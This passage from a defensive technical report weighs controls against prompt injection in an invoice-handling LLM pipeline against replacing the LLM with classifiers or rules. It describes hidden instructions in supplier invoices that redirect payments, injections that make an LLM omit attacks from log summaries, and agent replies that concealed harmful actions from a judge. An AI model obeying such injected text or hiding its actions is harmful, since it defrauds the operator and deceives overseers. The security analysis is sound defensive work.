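| Dual LLM | The quarantined LLM stores an account number that the planning LLM can pass on but not see | Supply a false number |
| Code, then execute | The planning LLM writes a program, as in CaMeL | Supply false values to the program, unless a policy blocks them |
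| Context minimisation | Software removes the original request after the LLM has turned it into a database query | Influence the query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an assistant that finds this month's invoices among a set of files and e-mails the information to the accounting department. If one LLM processes all the files together, a malicious file can contain instructions to open other documents and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, an isolated LLM examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can then do no more than get a file included among the invoices, which sending a real invoice would also achieve.

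The fictional company could sort its mail in much the same way, with one isolated LLM call for each message. Software can restrict the LLM's answer to the eight queue names by excluding, at every step, any token that couldn't continue one of them. Ordinary code then moves the message. An outsider can still get a message into the wrong queue but can't affect the next supplier's message or reach the tool that changes accounts. Hostile instructions could spread again if the company added a free-text field for the LLM's comments and another LLM later processed them.

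The six patterns differ in how much they reduce an application's usefulness. For an e-mail assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that planning in advance would rarely make it less useful, because the choice and order of its actions seldom depend on outsiders' text. CaMeL's AgentDojo results fit this fairly well, since turning on the policy checks, rather than planning in advance, cut its usefulness by about half. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason through ten example applications without measuring how the patterns perform in them, and they warn that no single pattern is likely to be enough.

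### A false figure in a permitted field

Suppose a dishonest supplier changes the total on an invoice from €4,300 to €4,800, and the company's software lets the LLM fill in the amount due. A format check can ensure that the field contains a number, but not that the number is right. The plan is unchanged, no forbidden tool call takes place, and the money goes to a supplier the company does owe. Label checks won't help either, because the policy must allow amounts to come from invoices for the LLM to be of any use here.

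Garby and colleagues regard cases like this as the "semantic limit" of defences that track where information came from. They point out that a case also remained in CaMeL's evaluation in which the user asks the agent to make a payment based on a document that is false. To stop that payment, the system would have to judge whether the document's content is believable or compare it with other information.

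The company can often check payments against its own records. It can require the total to match its purchase order and the account number to match the one on file, and send all other payments to a clerk. This shrinks $V$ in the earlier formula from every possible amount to the few that the company's records support. A purchase order for €4,300 would stop the false total of €4,800. If the company has no purchase order, or created it from the supplier's altered quotation, the check has nothing reliable to compare the payment with.

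Summaries are harder to control, because ordinary software can't list all the accurate ones. In the security-log experiments of *Poisoning the Watchtower*, an injection could succeed by making the LLM leave an attack out of its summary or describe it more mildly, without calling it harmless. Even an LLM with no tools can still mislead a manager who acts on its summary. A fixed format helps only with the parts of the summary that fit into it.

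### Does human approval hold?

*Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) lists explicit user confirmation among the measures that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends. Asking a person before each important action may still not catch the false figure, because the approver can judge only what is on the screen.

Suppose the screen shows nothing except the LLM's summary: "The paper merchant has moved to a new bank and asks us to update its account." If the thief's invoice leads the LLM to write the same sentence that a genuine request would produce, the clerk has no way to tell the two apart, and

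$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{theft}) = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{honest request}).$$

Approval based on a summary can catch manipulation only when the manipulation leaves some sign in the summary. A clerk who refuses 2% of honest requests would refuse only 2% of thefts that leave no such sign.

Human approval often works, but not reliably. In the public competition described earlier, many of the replies that followed a harmful action concealed it. The competition didn't test human approval directly, because the replies came after the action and participants were trying to hide the attack from a judge's scoring rules, not from an accounts clerk. Still, the result suggests that a company shouldn't assume the LLM's own account will expose the manipulation.

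Repetition further weakens approval. If the company receives 200 requests a month to change supplier details and one fraudulent request every two years, a clerk handles about 4,800 requests for each fraud. A clerk who approved everything without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading confirmation messages that annoy them. Even a careful person can miss some attacks, such as an outgoing e-mail that carries confidential data in characters the screen doesn't display.

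The company could reduce the burden by exempting actions that seem safe, such as e-mails to colleagues. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that this would prevent data from leaving the organisation but wouldn't stop an attacker from using the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. If the company does exempt some actions, fixed rules in ordinary software should decide which ones, because an attacker can try to influence the decision if the LLM makes it.

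Approval becomes much stronger when the clerk has evidence that the thief didn't supply. Ordinary software can show an image of the original invoice, the old and new account numbers, and how the company identified the sender. The clerk can then phone the merchant on a number already on file, not one printed on the invoice, so the thief would have to compromise the phone channel as well. The phone call matters more than having a person approve the change, as the fraud that TrendAI described shows. Staff read a false supplier's messages themselves, with no LLM in between, and were still deceived into redirecting payments after a long exchange.

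For other decisions, the approver may need to read the whole source. A manager deciding whether to sign a 60-page contract can't check a one-paragraph summary of it without opening the contract. If checking takes as long as the manager would have spent without the LLM, secure approval removes the time saving. Linking each statement in the summary to the passage it is based on would shorten the check, but it wouldn't reveal what the LLM left out.

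### Logs of refused requests

Deterministic controls also produce useful warnings. David C notes that attackers probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. He suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the LLM's full input and output.

OWASP recommends logging which agent requested which action, on what target, and whether the policy allowed it. The log should be in storage that the agent can't alter and that shows any tampering. OWASP also recommends watching for high refusal rates and for sensitive operations that follow the retrieval of outside content. At the fictional company, an example of the latter would be a request to change an account immediately after the LLM has processed a stranger's invoice.

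A refusal is better evidence of an attack when the system rarely refuses legitimate requests. In the CaMeL example, the interpreter also refuses honest bank changes, so a thief's single attempt would be hidden among about 200 ordinary refusals a month. If the LLM only sorts mail, and so never has a legitimate reason to request an account change, a single such request is worth investigating. The log will contain no sign of the attack if the thief has perfected it on another copy of the model, or has only put a false figure in a permitted field.

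### The German baseline

The BSI published its guidance, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, in November 2025. It defines evasion attacks as inputs that manipulate a model during use, including indirect prompt injection. Paganini reports that the guidance is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a pre-trained model. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the BSI compiled the countermeasures from public sources, checked that existing tools or software libraries include them, and doesn't claim the list is complete.

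Hussain, in *BSI*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, describes measures at four levels: the model and its inputs, the data and execution environment, interaction with outside systems, and the organisation. As a starting point, the guidance proposes three baseline measures:

- Minimise the actions that the model can trigger, leaving only those it needs for its task.
- Label data that the model has generated and make the basis for its decisions traceable.
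- Use structured prompts that separate the operator's instructions from other people's data.

Minimising the actions available to the LLM is a deterministic control if ordinary software enforces it, while structured prompts only make manipulation less likely to work. Labels and traceable reasons help a person check a decision, but a manipulated LLM may write a false explanation. A record made by ordinary software, such as one showing that an account number came from a particular attachment, is more dependable than the LLM's own explanation.

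The BSI cautions that there is "no single bullet proof solution", as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) presents a separate paper that the French cybersecurity agency wrote with the BSI. The paper also recommends limiting access rights, making decisions transparent, and having people supervise critical decisions.

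If the fictional company could adopt only one baseline measure, it should remove the account-changing tool from the LLM that sorts its mail. The LLM then can't directly change the merchant's bank details, even when a structured prompt fails. The clerk who takes over account changes still needs to make the phone call.

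## What do alternative models gain and lose?

Once the fictional company takes the account-changing tool away from its LLM, the LLM only has to sort mail into eight queues. Software sorted mail long before LLMs existed, so another model might do the job just as well and fail in fewer ways.

### What a fixed list of outputs rules out

The usual alternative for text is a classifier built on an encoder, a language model that converts a whole passage into one vector instead of writing a continuation. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are well-known encoders. A developer adds a final layer with one score per category, then fine-tunes the model on labelled examples. If $h(x)$ is the vector for message $x$, the probability of queue $j$ is

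$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,w_j \cdot h(x) + b_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{\,w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k}},$$

where training sets the weights $w_j$ and $b_j$. The software picks the queue with the highest probability.

The thief's white text can change $h(x)$ and therefore the eight probabilities, but the classifier still outputs nothing else. The thief can get a message into the wrong queue but can't make the classifier request a payment, because it has no output that means "send money". An encoder also always returns a valid class, while a model that generates text can return something that matches no class (*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?*, 2026).

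An LLM with no tools and only eight permitted answers has the same protection, so replacing it with a classifier adds little worst-case safety. A classifier is harder to make dangerous by accident, though, because nobody can give it new abilities by editing a template. The safety of both depends on what happens after sorting. If the company automatically pays everything in the queue for new invoices, either model can trigger a payment by choosing that queue.

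### Six alternatives side by side

| Alternative | Wording sensitivity | Hidden instructions | Data drift | Behavioural drift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More resistant hosted LLM | Remains | Succeed less often | Often copes with new layouts | Remains | Good without training data |
| Smaller LLM under the operator's control | Remains, sometimes worse | Can succeed | Copes less well | Operator can prevent it | Lower unless fine-tuned |
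| Fine-tuned text classifier | No prompt, but wording of messages matters | Can only change the label | Needs new labels and retraining | Operator can prevent it | Often best with thousands of labels |
| Statistical model on structured fields | None, if the fields don't come from free text | No text to carry them, but fields can be false | Needs new data and refitting | Operator can prevent it | Usually best on tables with ample data |
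| Written rules | A typo can defeat a rule | Can only trigger or avoid a rule | Someone must rewrite the rules | None | Exact on narrow conditions, poor on free text |
| Person | Usually copes with typos | Can't see white text, but visible text can deceive | Can notice a change and ask | Fatigue and staff turnover instead | Varies between people |

Switching to a more resistant LLM is the smallest change. It is worthwhile for a company whose current model resists attacks poorly, given the gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's tests. But switching only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and the provider can still change the model.

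A smaller LLM on the company's own computers solves that last problem if the company also keeps the serving software fixed. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model. *BTZSC* (2026) tested models on text classification with instructions but no examples, and scored them by macro F1, which gives every category equal weight and penalises both missed items and wrong assignments. Two Gemma models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters scored 0.28 and 0.36. Qwen3-4B scored 0.65, while Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, which are similar in size, only reached the mid-0.40s. The best LLM, with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.67, about 0.05 below an 8-billion-parameter model specialised in ranking how well texts match.

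Written rules suit conditions that someone can state exactly. The rule "If the account number differs from the one on file, hold the payment" works however persuasive the invoice is. But the rule "If the message contains 'overdue', treat it as a reminder" misses a clerk's misspelling, "ovredue", and wrongly matches "our last payment to you was not overdue".

People are not a perfectly consistent standard either. In a hospital study described below, five clinicians rated the quality of LLMs' reasoning. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.79 depending on the task and the aspect they were rating, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two clerks may also disagree about whether an angry reminder belongs in the queue for disputes.

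### Accuracy on text

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The LLMs received a description of the task, with or without a few labelled examples. The table gives the best macro F1 for each type of model, in per cent:

| Task | Training examples | Best encoder | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
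| Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News stories, four topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

The LLMs did better than the encoders on film reviews, equally well on short phrases and worse on the other two. However, the encoders had far more training data than most companies could label, and both LLMs are older than the current leading models. A company choosing today might therefore see a smaller advantage for encoders, or none.

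Valdes Gonzalez concludes that using LLMs for routine classification can be wasteful, because the encoders cost about one to two orders of magnitude less to run. For film reviews, which averaged over 300 tokens each, a million classifications cost between \$843 and \$2,120 with an LLM and between \$12 and \$33 with an encoder. The saving matters less to a small operation such as the fictional company, whose 10,000 monthly messages would cost at most about \$21 a month to classify with an LLM at those prices. Labelling 5,000 messages to train a classifier would take 83 hours at a minute each, and the company would be unlikely to recover that expense through cheaper processing. A classifier makes much more sense if clerks have already sorted thousands of old messages.

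Two other comparisons favour trained models on business text, though neither used a leading LLM. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) compared models at sorting survey responses at Walmart into 16 classes. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5. RoBERTa processed 10,000 responses in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took six hours.

The other test is closer to the invoice example. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) used 231 e-mails from one person's multilingual inbox. The simplest trained model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. It identified the type of 78.8% of the e-mails. Jev 1.14, a "typed decision model" that returns one of the supplied options instead of free text, scored 72.7%. The margins of error for these two models overlap, so their ranking could be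 due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.1%, the same as always choosing the most common type. On urgency, the logistic regression scored 73.6%, only about 4 points above always choosing the most common level.

A model given no training examples depends on good definitions of the categories. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the methods in 24 published papers with Jev. Fine-tuned models outperformed Jev on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. Jev matched the papers' methods on some test sets whose label definitions cited guidelines for annotators, and did worse on many whose definitions did not. Eight queues with a page of written guidance are a fairly favourable case for a model without training examples.

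Tasks that require outside knowledge also favour LLMs. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders with roughly 100 million parameters to LLMs with 7 to 8 billion. The LLM was 85.7% accurate at deciding whether statements were true or false, against 75.7% for the best encoder. The best encoder did better at identifying legal text in source code, with 96.0% accuracy against 80.3%. A few thousand examples can teach an encoder what a legal notice looks like, but they don't contain enough facts for it to check new claims.

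Some of these gaps are due more to training than to the type of model. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that a fully fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters beat RoBERTa. A company with the labeled data and hardware could therefore fine-tune an LLM instead, but it would still need to restrict what the LLM can output.

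### Accuracy on tables

When the input is a table of numbers and categories, the usual alternatives are logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no splits. The best comparisons come from hospitals and report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

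*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that boosted trees far outperformed GPT-4 on datasets of 28,880 and 393,576 records. Newer LLMs have narrowed the gap. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 LLMs on both structured records and doctors' notes. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) predicted which emergency patients at Weill Cornell and Vanderbilt medical centres would return and need admission within nine days.

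| Study and task | Trained model | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues: discharge within a day | 0.847 | 0.629 (GPT-4) |
| Brown and colleagues: transfer to intensive care | 0.894 | 0.602 (GPT-4) |
| Zhu, Gao and colleagues: death in hospital, from records, full training data | 0.943 | 0.860 (GPT-4o) |
| The same task, 10 training examples | 0.800 | 0.860 (GPT-4o) |
| Zhu, Gao and colleagues: death in hospital, from first day's notes | 0.880 | 0.908 (DeepSeek-R1) |
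| Liu and colleagues: return visit, Weill Cornell | 0.723 | 0.746 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Liu and colleagues: return visit, Vanderbilt | 0.799 | 0.789 (GPT-5 mini) |

The LLM outperformed the trained model on notes, which is impressive because the trained model's pretraining had included notes from the same database. But with structured records and ample data, the trained model still performed much better.

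The two results from Liu and colleagues show how much local data can matter. At Vanderbilt, a logistic regression on structured fields did as well as an LLM that also had the patient's notes. The researchers think the structured fields there already contained most of the useful information. Only 106 of the 10,000 visits led to a return admission, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in either direction. At Weill Cornell, the 0.023 gain required about 17,600 tokens per patient, and 24% of the LLM's intermediate summaries contained at least one clinical claim that the record didn't support.

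LLMs do best on tables when training data are very scarce. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) compared LLMs with conventional models on three clinical datasets published after the LLMs' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers gave each model data on 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes, then tested it on 400 others. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did about as well with 10 patients as the conventional models did with 50. When the researchers replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes and rescaled the values, this advantage disappeared. The LLMs had apparently made up for the small number of examples by using medical knowledge from their training.

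Their probabilities were poor until the researchers recalibrated them, because nearly all were close to 0 or 1. A company that sends doubtful cases to a clerk needs probabilities that distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones.

Results on financial tables are closer. *BoostLLM* (2026) compared XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, with fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B on nine datasets. With 128 training examples, XGBoost averaged 78.5. The LLM averaged 74.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and 79.7 with a new fine-tuning method that borrows the idea of boosting. The new method led XGBoost by 3.2 points on predicting income but by only 0.2 on credit risk. With 256 examples, XGBoost's average rose to 81.3. A company predicting late payments from a few hundred past invoices would have little reason to start with an LLM.

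### Choosing genes with a statistical method and with LLMs

An LLM can also do worse than a simple filter at applying an explicit numerical rule. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table from DESeq2, a statistical program that estimates which genes differ in activity between two groups of samples. The table included an adjusted p-value for each gene, where a lower value means stronger evidence of a difference. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and compared lists of genes with the Jaccard index:

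$$J(A,B) = \frac{\text{genes in both lists}}{\text{genes in either list}}.$$

One prompt asked for every gene with an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and up to 0.10. A spreadsheet filter would find all 35. Scored against the correct list, GPT-5.2's answer got 0.47, Gemini's 0.28 and Claude's 0. Gemini's list probably contained all 35 genes, based on a second measure. It may have included all 127 genes with adjusted p-values up to 0.15, since 35 divided by 127 is 0.28. Repeated runs usually produced identical output, so checking for consistency would not have revealed the errors.

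The study is better known for its test of prompt wording. Each model chose 20 of the 127 borderline genes under each of two similar prompts. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 genes, Gemini's shared 3 and Claude's were identical. Each model had been very stable when the prompt stayed the same.

The prompts gave the models different instructions, which may explain what looks like extreme prompt sensitivity. The first was to use both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence, and the second was to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but acknowledges the shift in emphasis. A good analyst would probably have changed the list too, so Gemini's low overlap may mean that it followed the instructions, while Claude may have failed by returning identical lists. In a separate ranking test, none of the 20 names that Claude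 returned in each run appeared in the table.

Riasat's ranking scores have a similar weakness, because the reference list used only p-values while the prompt specified both criteria. The filtering task is much stronger evidence because it had one correct answer, but it used only one dataset, and newer models are now available.

In a statistical program, the criterion is a line of code. Changing it from p-value to effect size changes the list, as it should, but rephrasing an e-mail about the analysis doesn't. The same applies to the fictional company's list of invoices more than 30 days late.

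### Are simpler models hard to fool?

Spammers were evading simple classifiers long before anyone injected a prompt. In 2005 Lowd and Meek studied "good word" attacks, in which a spammer adds words that are common in honest mail. Many filters of the time added up evidence word by word:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_j c_j n_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of times word $j$ appears, $c_j$ is its weight and a positive score means spam. If a message scores 3 and each added good word lowers the score by 0.25, 13 such words get it through. The senders who padded phishing e-mails with a romance novel were apparently trying the same trick on AI filters.

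TextFooler, from 2019, makes subtler changes. According to *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), it deletes words one at a time to find those that most affect the output, looks for synonyms whose vectors are close to those of the original words, and uses another model to check that the sentence still means nearly the same. An attacker might be able to move a reminder out of its queue just by replacing "overdue" with "outstanding".

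Recent evidence on small edits is mixed. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of text-message spam filters, found that fine-tuning made LLMs more resistant to deliberate edits. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic edits, such as synonyms and distracting sentences, barely affect Jev. The paper's own attacks therefore let the adversary write the material the model uses to make its decision, which is closer to the position of someone who sends an invoice.

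Zhang and colleagues tested models on Chinese hate speech, both in plain form and disguised by replacing words with emoji or sound-alikes. BERT's accuracy fell from 88.1% on plain text to 82.8% on sound-alikes, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 72.8% to 68.6%. BERT was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell slightly more. It had also trained on examples with the same disguises, so a new disguise might lower its accuracy more.

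A classifier is therefore much safer than an LLM with a payment tool, but it isn't necessarily harder to trick into assigning the wrong category. The risk to the company depends on what a wrong category allows. For example, a supplier gains nothing by getting a reminder into the wrong queue, but getting past a filter is all a spammer wants.

A classifier has no prompt, which removes one source of variation, although a different training set can also change its results. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, GPT-4 identified spam with 92.8% accuracy without examples in the prompt, 87.4% with randomly chosen examples, and 96.4% with ten examples that the researchers had tailored to its mistakes.

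### Frozen models in a changing mailbox

A classifier on the company's own server won't change overnight, but the mail will. Suppose the company trained it when there was one reminder for every four new invoices, and it gives a vague message a 30% chance of being a reminder and a 70% chance of being a new invoice. A recession then makes reminders as common as new invoices. If messages of each kind look the same as before, the correct odds are

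$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new ratio of reminders to invoices}}{\text{old ratio}} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{1}{1/4} \approx 1.7,$$

which is a 63% chance of a reminder. The frozen classifier still chooses new invoices. The company can correct this without retraining if it knows the new ratio, but the formula doesn't help when the wording changes as well.

A classifier is harder to adapt when policy changes. When the finance director moves reminders about disputed invoices to another queue, the company can add a sentence to an LLM's template and test the result the same day. A classifier needs new labels and retraining, because its old examples are labelled with the old queue. If the director adds a ninth queue, the classifier can't use it until it is retrained. An LLM also often handles a new invoice layout better, because it was trained on far more varied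 text than one company's mailbox.

Statistical models have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues cite extensive evidence that trained clinical models perform worse when they are moved to another hospital, or even to another site in the same network. A company that replaces a hosted LLM with a frozen model therefore avoids the provider's unannounced changes, but it must notice for itself when the model needs updating. The company can at least choose when to update and, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, go back to the previous version if the new one is worse.

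### Using an LLM offline

Some designs use an LLM's knowledge of language without having it process live mail. The company could have an LLM label 5,000 old messages, ask clerks to check a sample, and train a classifier on the results. The classifier wouldn't change if the provider altered the LLM. White text in an old invoice could still make the LLM mislabel it, but that couldn't trigger a payment, and the clerks would have time to find the mistake.

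The classifier will also learn the labeller's systematic mistakes. If the LLM always mistakes credit notes for invoices, a classifier trained on 5,000 of its labels will learn to do the same. Label quality can vary greatly between tasks that seem alike. *Training with ML-labeled Data via Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) used RoBERTa models, not LLMs, as automatic labellers, each fine-tuned on 128 examples per class. The labels were 92.8% accurate when sentiment was classified as positive or negative, but only 58.3% on a five-point scale.

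An LLM can also write the classifier. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) had an LLM design classifiers that run on an encoder with fixed parameters. On small training subsets, these classifiers beat ordinary fine-tuning in all five tasks, by 0.4 to 7.4 points, though a stronger form of fine-tuning did better than they did on three. The encoder did almost as well without the LLM's contribution on three tasks. That contribution made a large difference only in separating subjective from objective sentences, where it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 94.4%.

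For tables, *MedFeat* (2026) uses an LLM to propose new features (quantities calculated from the existing columns) and leaves the clinical prediction to logistic regression or XGBoost. For the fictional company, an LLM might suggest dividing the days since an invoice by the agreed payment term. Someone can inspect a formula like that before using it, just as a manager can review rules that an LLM has drafted. Either is much easier than inspecting an LLM's response to every future message.

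### Passing on the hard cases

Another design gives every message to a classifier and passes the uncertain ones to an LLM or a person. Mathur and colleagues combined RoBERTa with GPT-3.5 and raised F1 from RoBERTa's 96% to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 alone.

If a clerk costs $c_h$ per message, a misplaced message costs $c_e$, and the classifier's choice has probability $p$ of being right, the company should use the clerk when

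$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_h}{c_e},$$

assuming that the clerk is always right. If a mistake costs five times as much as the clerk, the cutoff is 0.8.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested this approach on support tickets, with illustrative costs of 1 for holding back a ticket and 5 for an error. The approach lowered the average cost per ticket by 38%, from 0.763 to 0.472. The researchers chose the cutoff from separate data and arrived at 0.60 rather than 0.8, because a model's stated confidence can differ from its real chance of being right. The saving would change with the costs, which a company would have to estimate for itself.

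Attackers can exploit the handover from the classifier to the LLM. If the classifier passes on 5% of honest mail, the LLM processes only about 500 of the company's 10,000 monthly messages. But a thief can write a message odd enough to make the classifier uncertain, so the share of hostile messages that reach the LLM could be close to 100%. The LLM therefore needs the same limits on its tools as one that handles all the mail.

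A thief who wants to avoid the clerk can instead try to write a message that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence. *JevAdvBench* points out that researchers usually evaluate this kind of safeguard on harmless inputs, where nobody is trying to make the model confidently wrong. The company should therefore send every request to change bank details to a clerk, even when the classifier is 99% confident.

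## When should the LLM be kept, restricted or replaced?

The fictional company can send changes of bank details to a clerk and still use an LLM for the rest of its mail. That choice depends on the residual risk, which is what remains after all controls are in place. David C of the NCSC writes that if a system's security can't tolerate that risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He adds that both the developers and the people responsible for the risk need to understand this, because no product will remove prompt injection completely.

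This test is sensible, but a company should apply it to each task separately, not to the whole pipeline. Mistakes in sorting mail and in changing bank accounts have very different consequences, so the company can keep the LLM for one and replace it for the other. It should also apply the test to whatever would replace the LLM, because a thief can deceive a clerk too, and a classifier may missort more mail than the LLM does.

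### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organisations make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to use an AI system at all, once they understand its likely effects. When they plan how to manage the risks, they should also consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". They can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. Someone should have the means and the responsibility to switch off a system whose results don't match its intended use.

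NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions. According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the privacy organisation EPIC, the playbook recommends giving risk teams the resources to consider manual and semi-automated methods and to catalogue designs that have failed. NIST doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, so each organisation has to choose and document its own. NIST is revising the framework.

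The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on robustness cover only systems it classifies as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, but the article doesn't specify when to choose a different model.

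Article 15 also does not define an "appropriate" level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard these provisions may be to implement, partly to help the people drafting technical standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays to those standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

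Annex III includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, so a pipeline that screens CVs would probably have to comply, while one that sorts suppliers' invoices probably wouldn't. For most systems already in use on the relevant date, the rules will apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the model in an old CV-screening system may therefore bring it under the rules.

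US banks have had guidance on model risk since 2011, but the current version doesn't cover LLMs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a revision made jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and they don't enforce the guidance even for the models it covers. They also excluded simple rules with no statistical theory behind them. A trained classifier probably does count as a model, so a bank that replaced an LLM with one could move from a system outside the guidance to one inside it. The LLM's exclusion isn't evidence that it is safer. Banks should let their own risk practices guide the controls on excluded tools, according to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post.

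In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. It creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, but examiners may consider whether a bank can suspend an AI system and reverse its harmful actions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that they may also consider the system's permissions and the consequences of its decisions. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. US supervisors were already asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they can shut the agents down before the framework appeared, according to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters and are cited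 in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### A procedure for deciding

Official guidance leaves the choice to the operator. The procedure below starts with consequences because the operator can work them out without knowing how often attacks succeed.

1. List what each output can trigger. The list should include what other software and people do with the output, such as automatically paying every invoice in a queue.
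2. Bound the worst outcome. For prompt injection, David C equates the worst case with giving the attacker direct access to the LLM's tools. With the account-changing tool, a thief could redirect payments to every supplier, not just the paper merchant. If the company pays its suppliers €2 million a month and nobody notices for two weeks, it could lose about €1 million.
3. Remove every privilege that the task doesn't need, then work out the worst outcome again.
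4. Measure what remains. Zhou suggests a shadow deployment, in which the LLM runs alongside the existing process and the company records its outputs without acting on them. Clerks continue to sort the mail, and the company compares their choices with the LLM's.
5. Compare the alternatives on the same messages and with the same privileges. Otherwise a classifier may look safer than an LLM only because nobody gave the classifier a dangerous tool.
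6. Decide in advance which results will trigger a fallback, and what the fallback is. Zhou warns that even well-designed tests may fail to influence practice if no rule connects their results to actions, such as blocking a release or starting an incident response.

For the fictional company, the first three steps might produce this list:

| Output | What it triggers | Worst result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
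| Queue name | Software moves the message | A late reply or payment | Keep |
| "New invoices", if payment is automatic | Software pays the invoice | The company pays a false invoice | Pay only if a purchase order and the account on file match |
| New account number | Software changes the supplier's record | Later payments go to a thief | Remove the tool and send the request to a clerk |
| Summary of a dispute | A manager offers a settlement | The manager accepts bad terms | Show the manager the original letter |

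A manual fallback is easy to neglect while the LLM works well. Sorting 10,000 messages by hand at a minute each takes 167 hours, about a month of full-time work for one person. If the company has reassigned the clerks who used to do this, manual sorting isn't a usable fallback. NIST recommends contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI systems from outside suppliers, and the same precaution makes sense for a mailbox that the business depends on. The company could keep a tested classifier ready or train a few employees to take over the most urgent queues.

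### The invoice example in numbers

All the costs and error rates in this example are invented. Suppose an ordinary sorting error costs the company €20 in delay and staff time, and a fraudulent payment costs €50,000. The LLM makes errors on 3% of documents and obeys 0.5% of hostile ones. A classifier makes errors on 5%, and 20% of hostile documents make it choose the wrong queue, but it can't change an account. The expected monthly cost of each is

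$$N e\,c_e + H p\,C,$$

where $N$ is the 10,000 monthly documents, $e$ is the ordinary error rate and $c_e$ is the €20 cost of an error. $H$ is the number of hostile documents, $p$ is the share that succeed, and $C$ is the cost of each success. For the LLM with the account-changing tool, $C$ is €50,000. For the classifier it is only €20.

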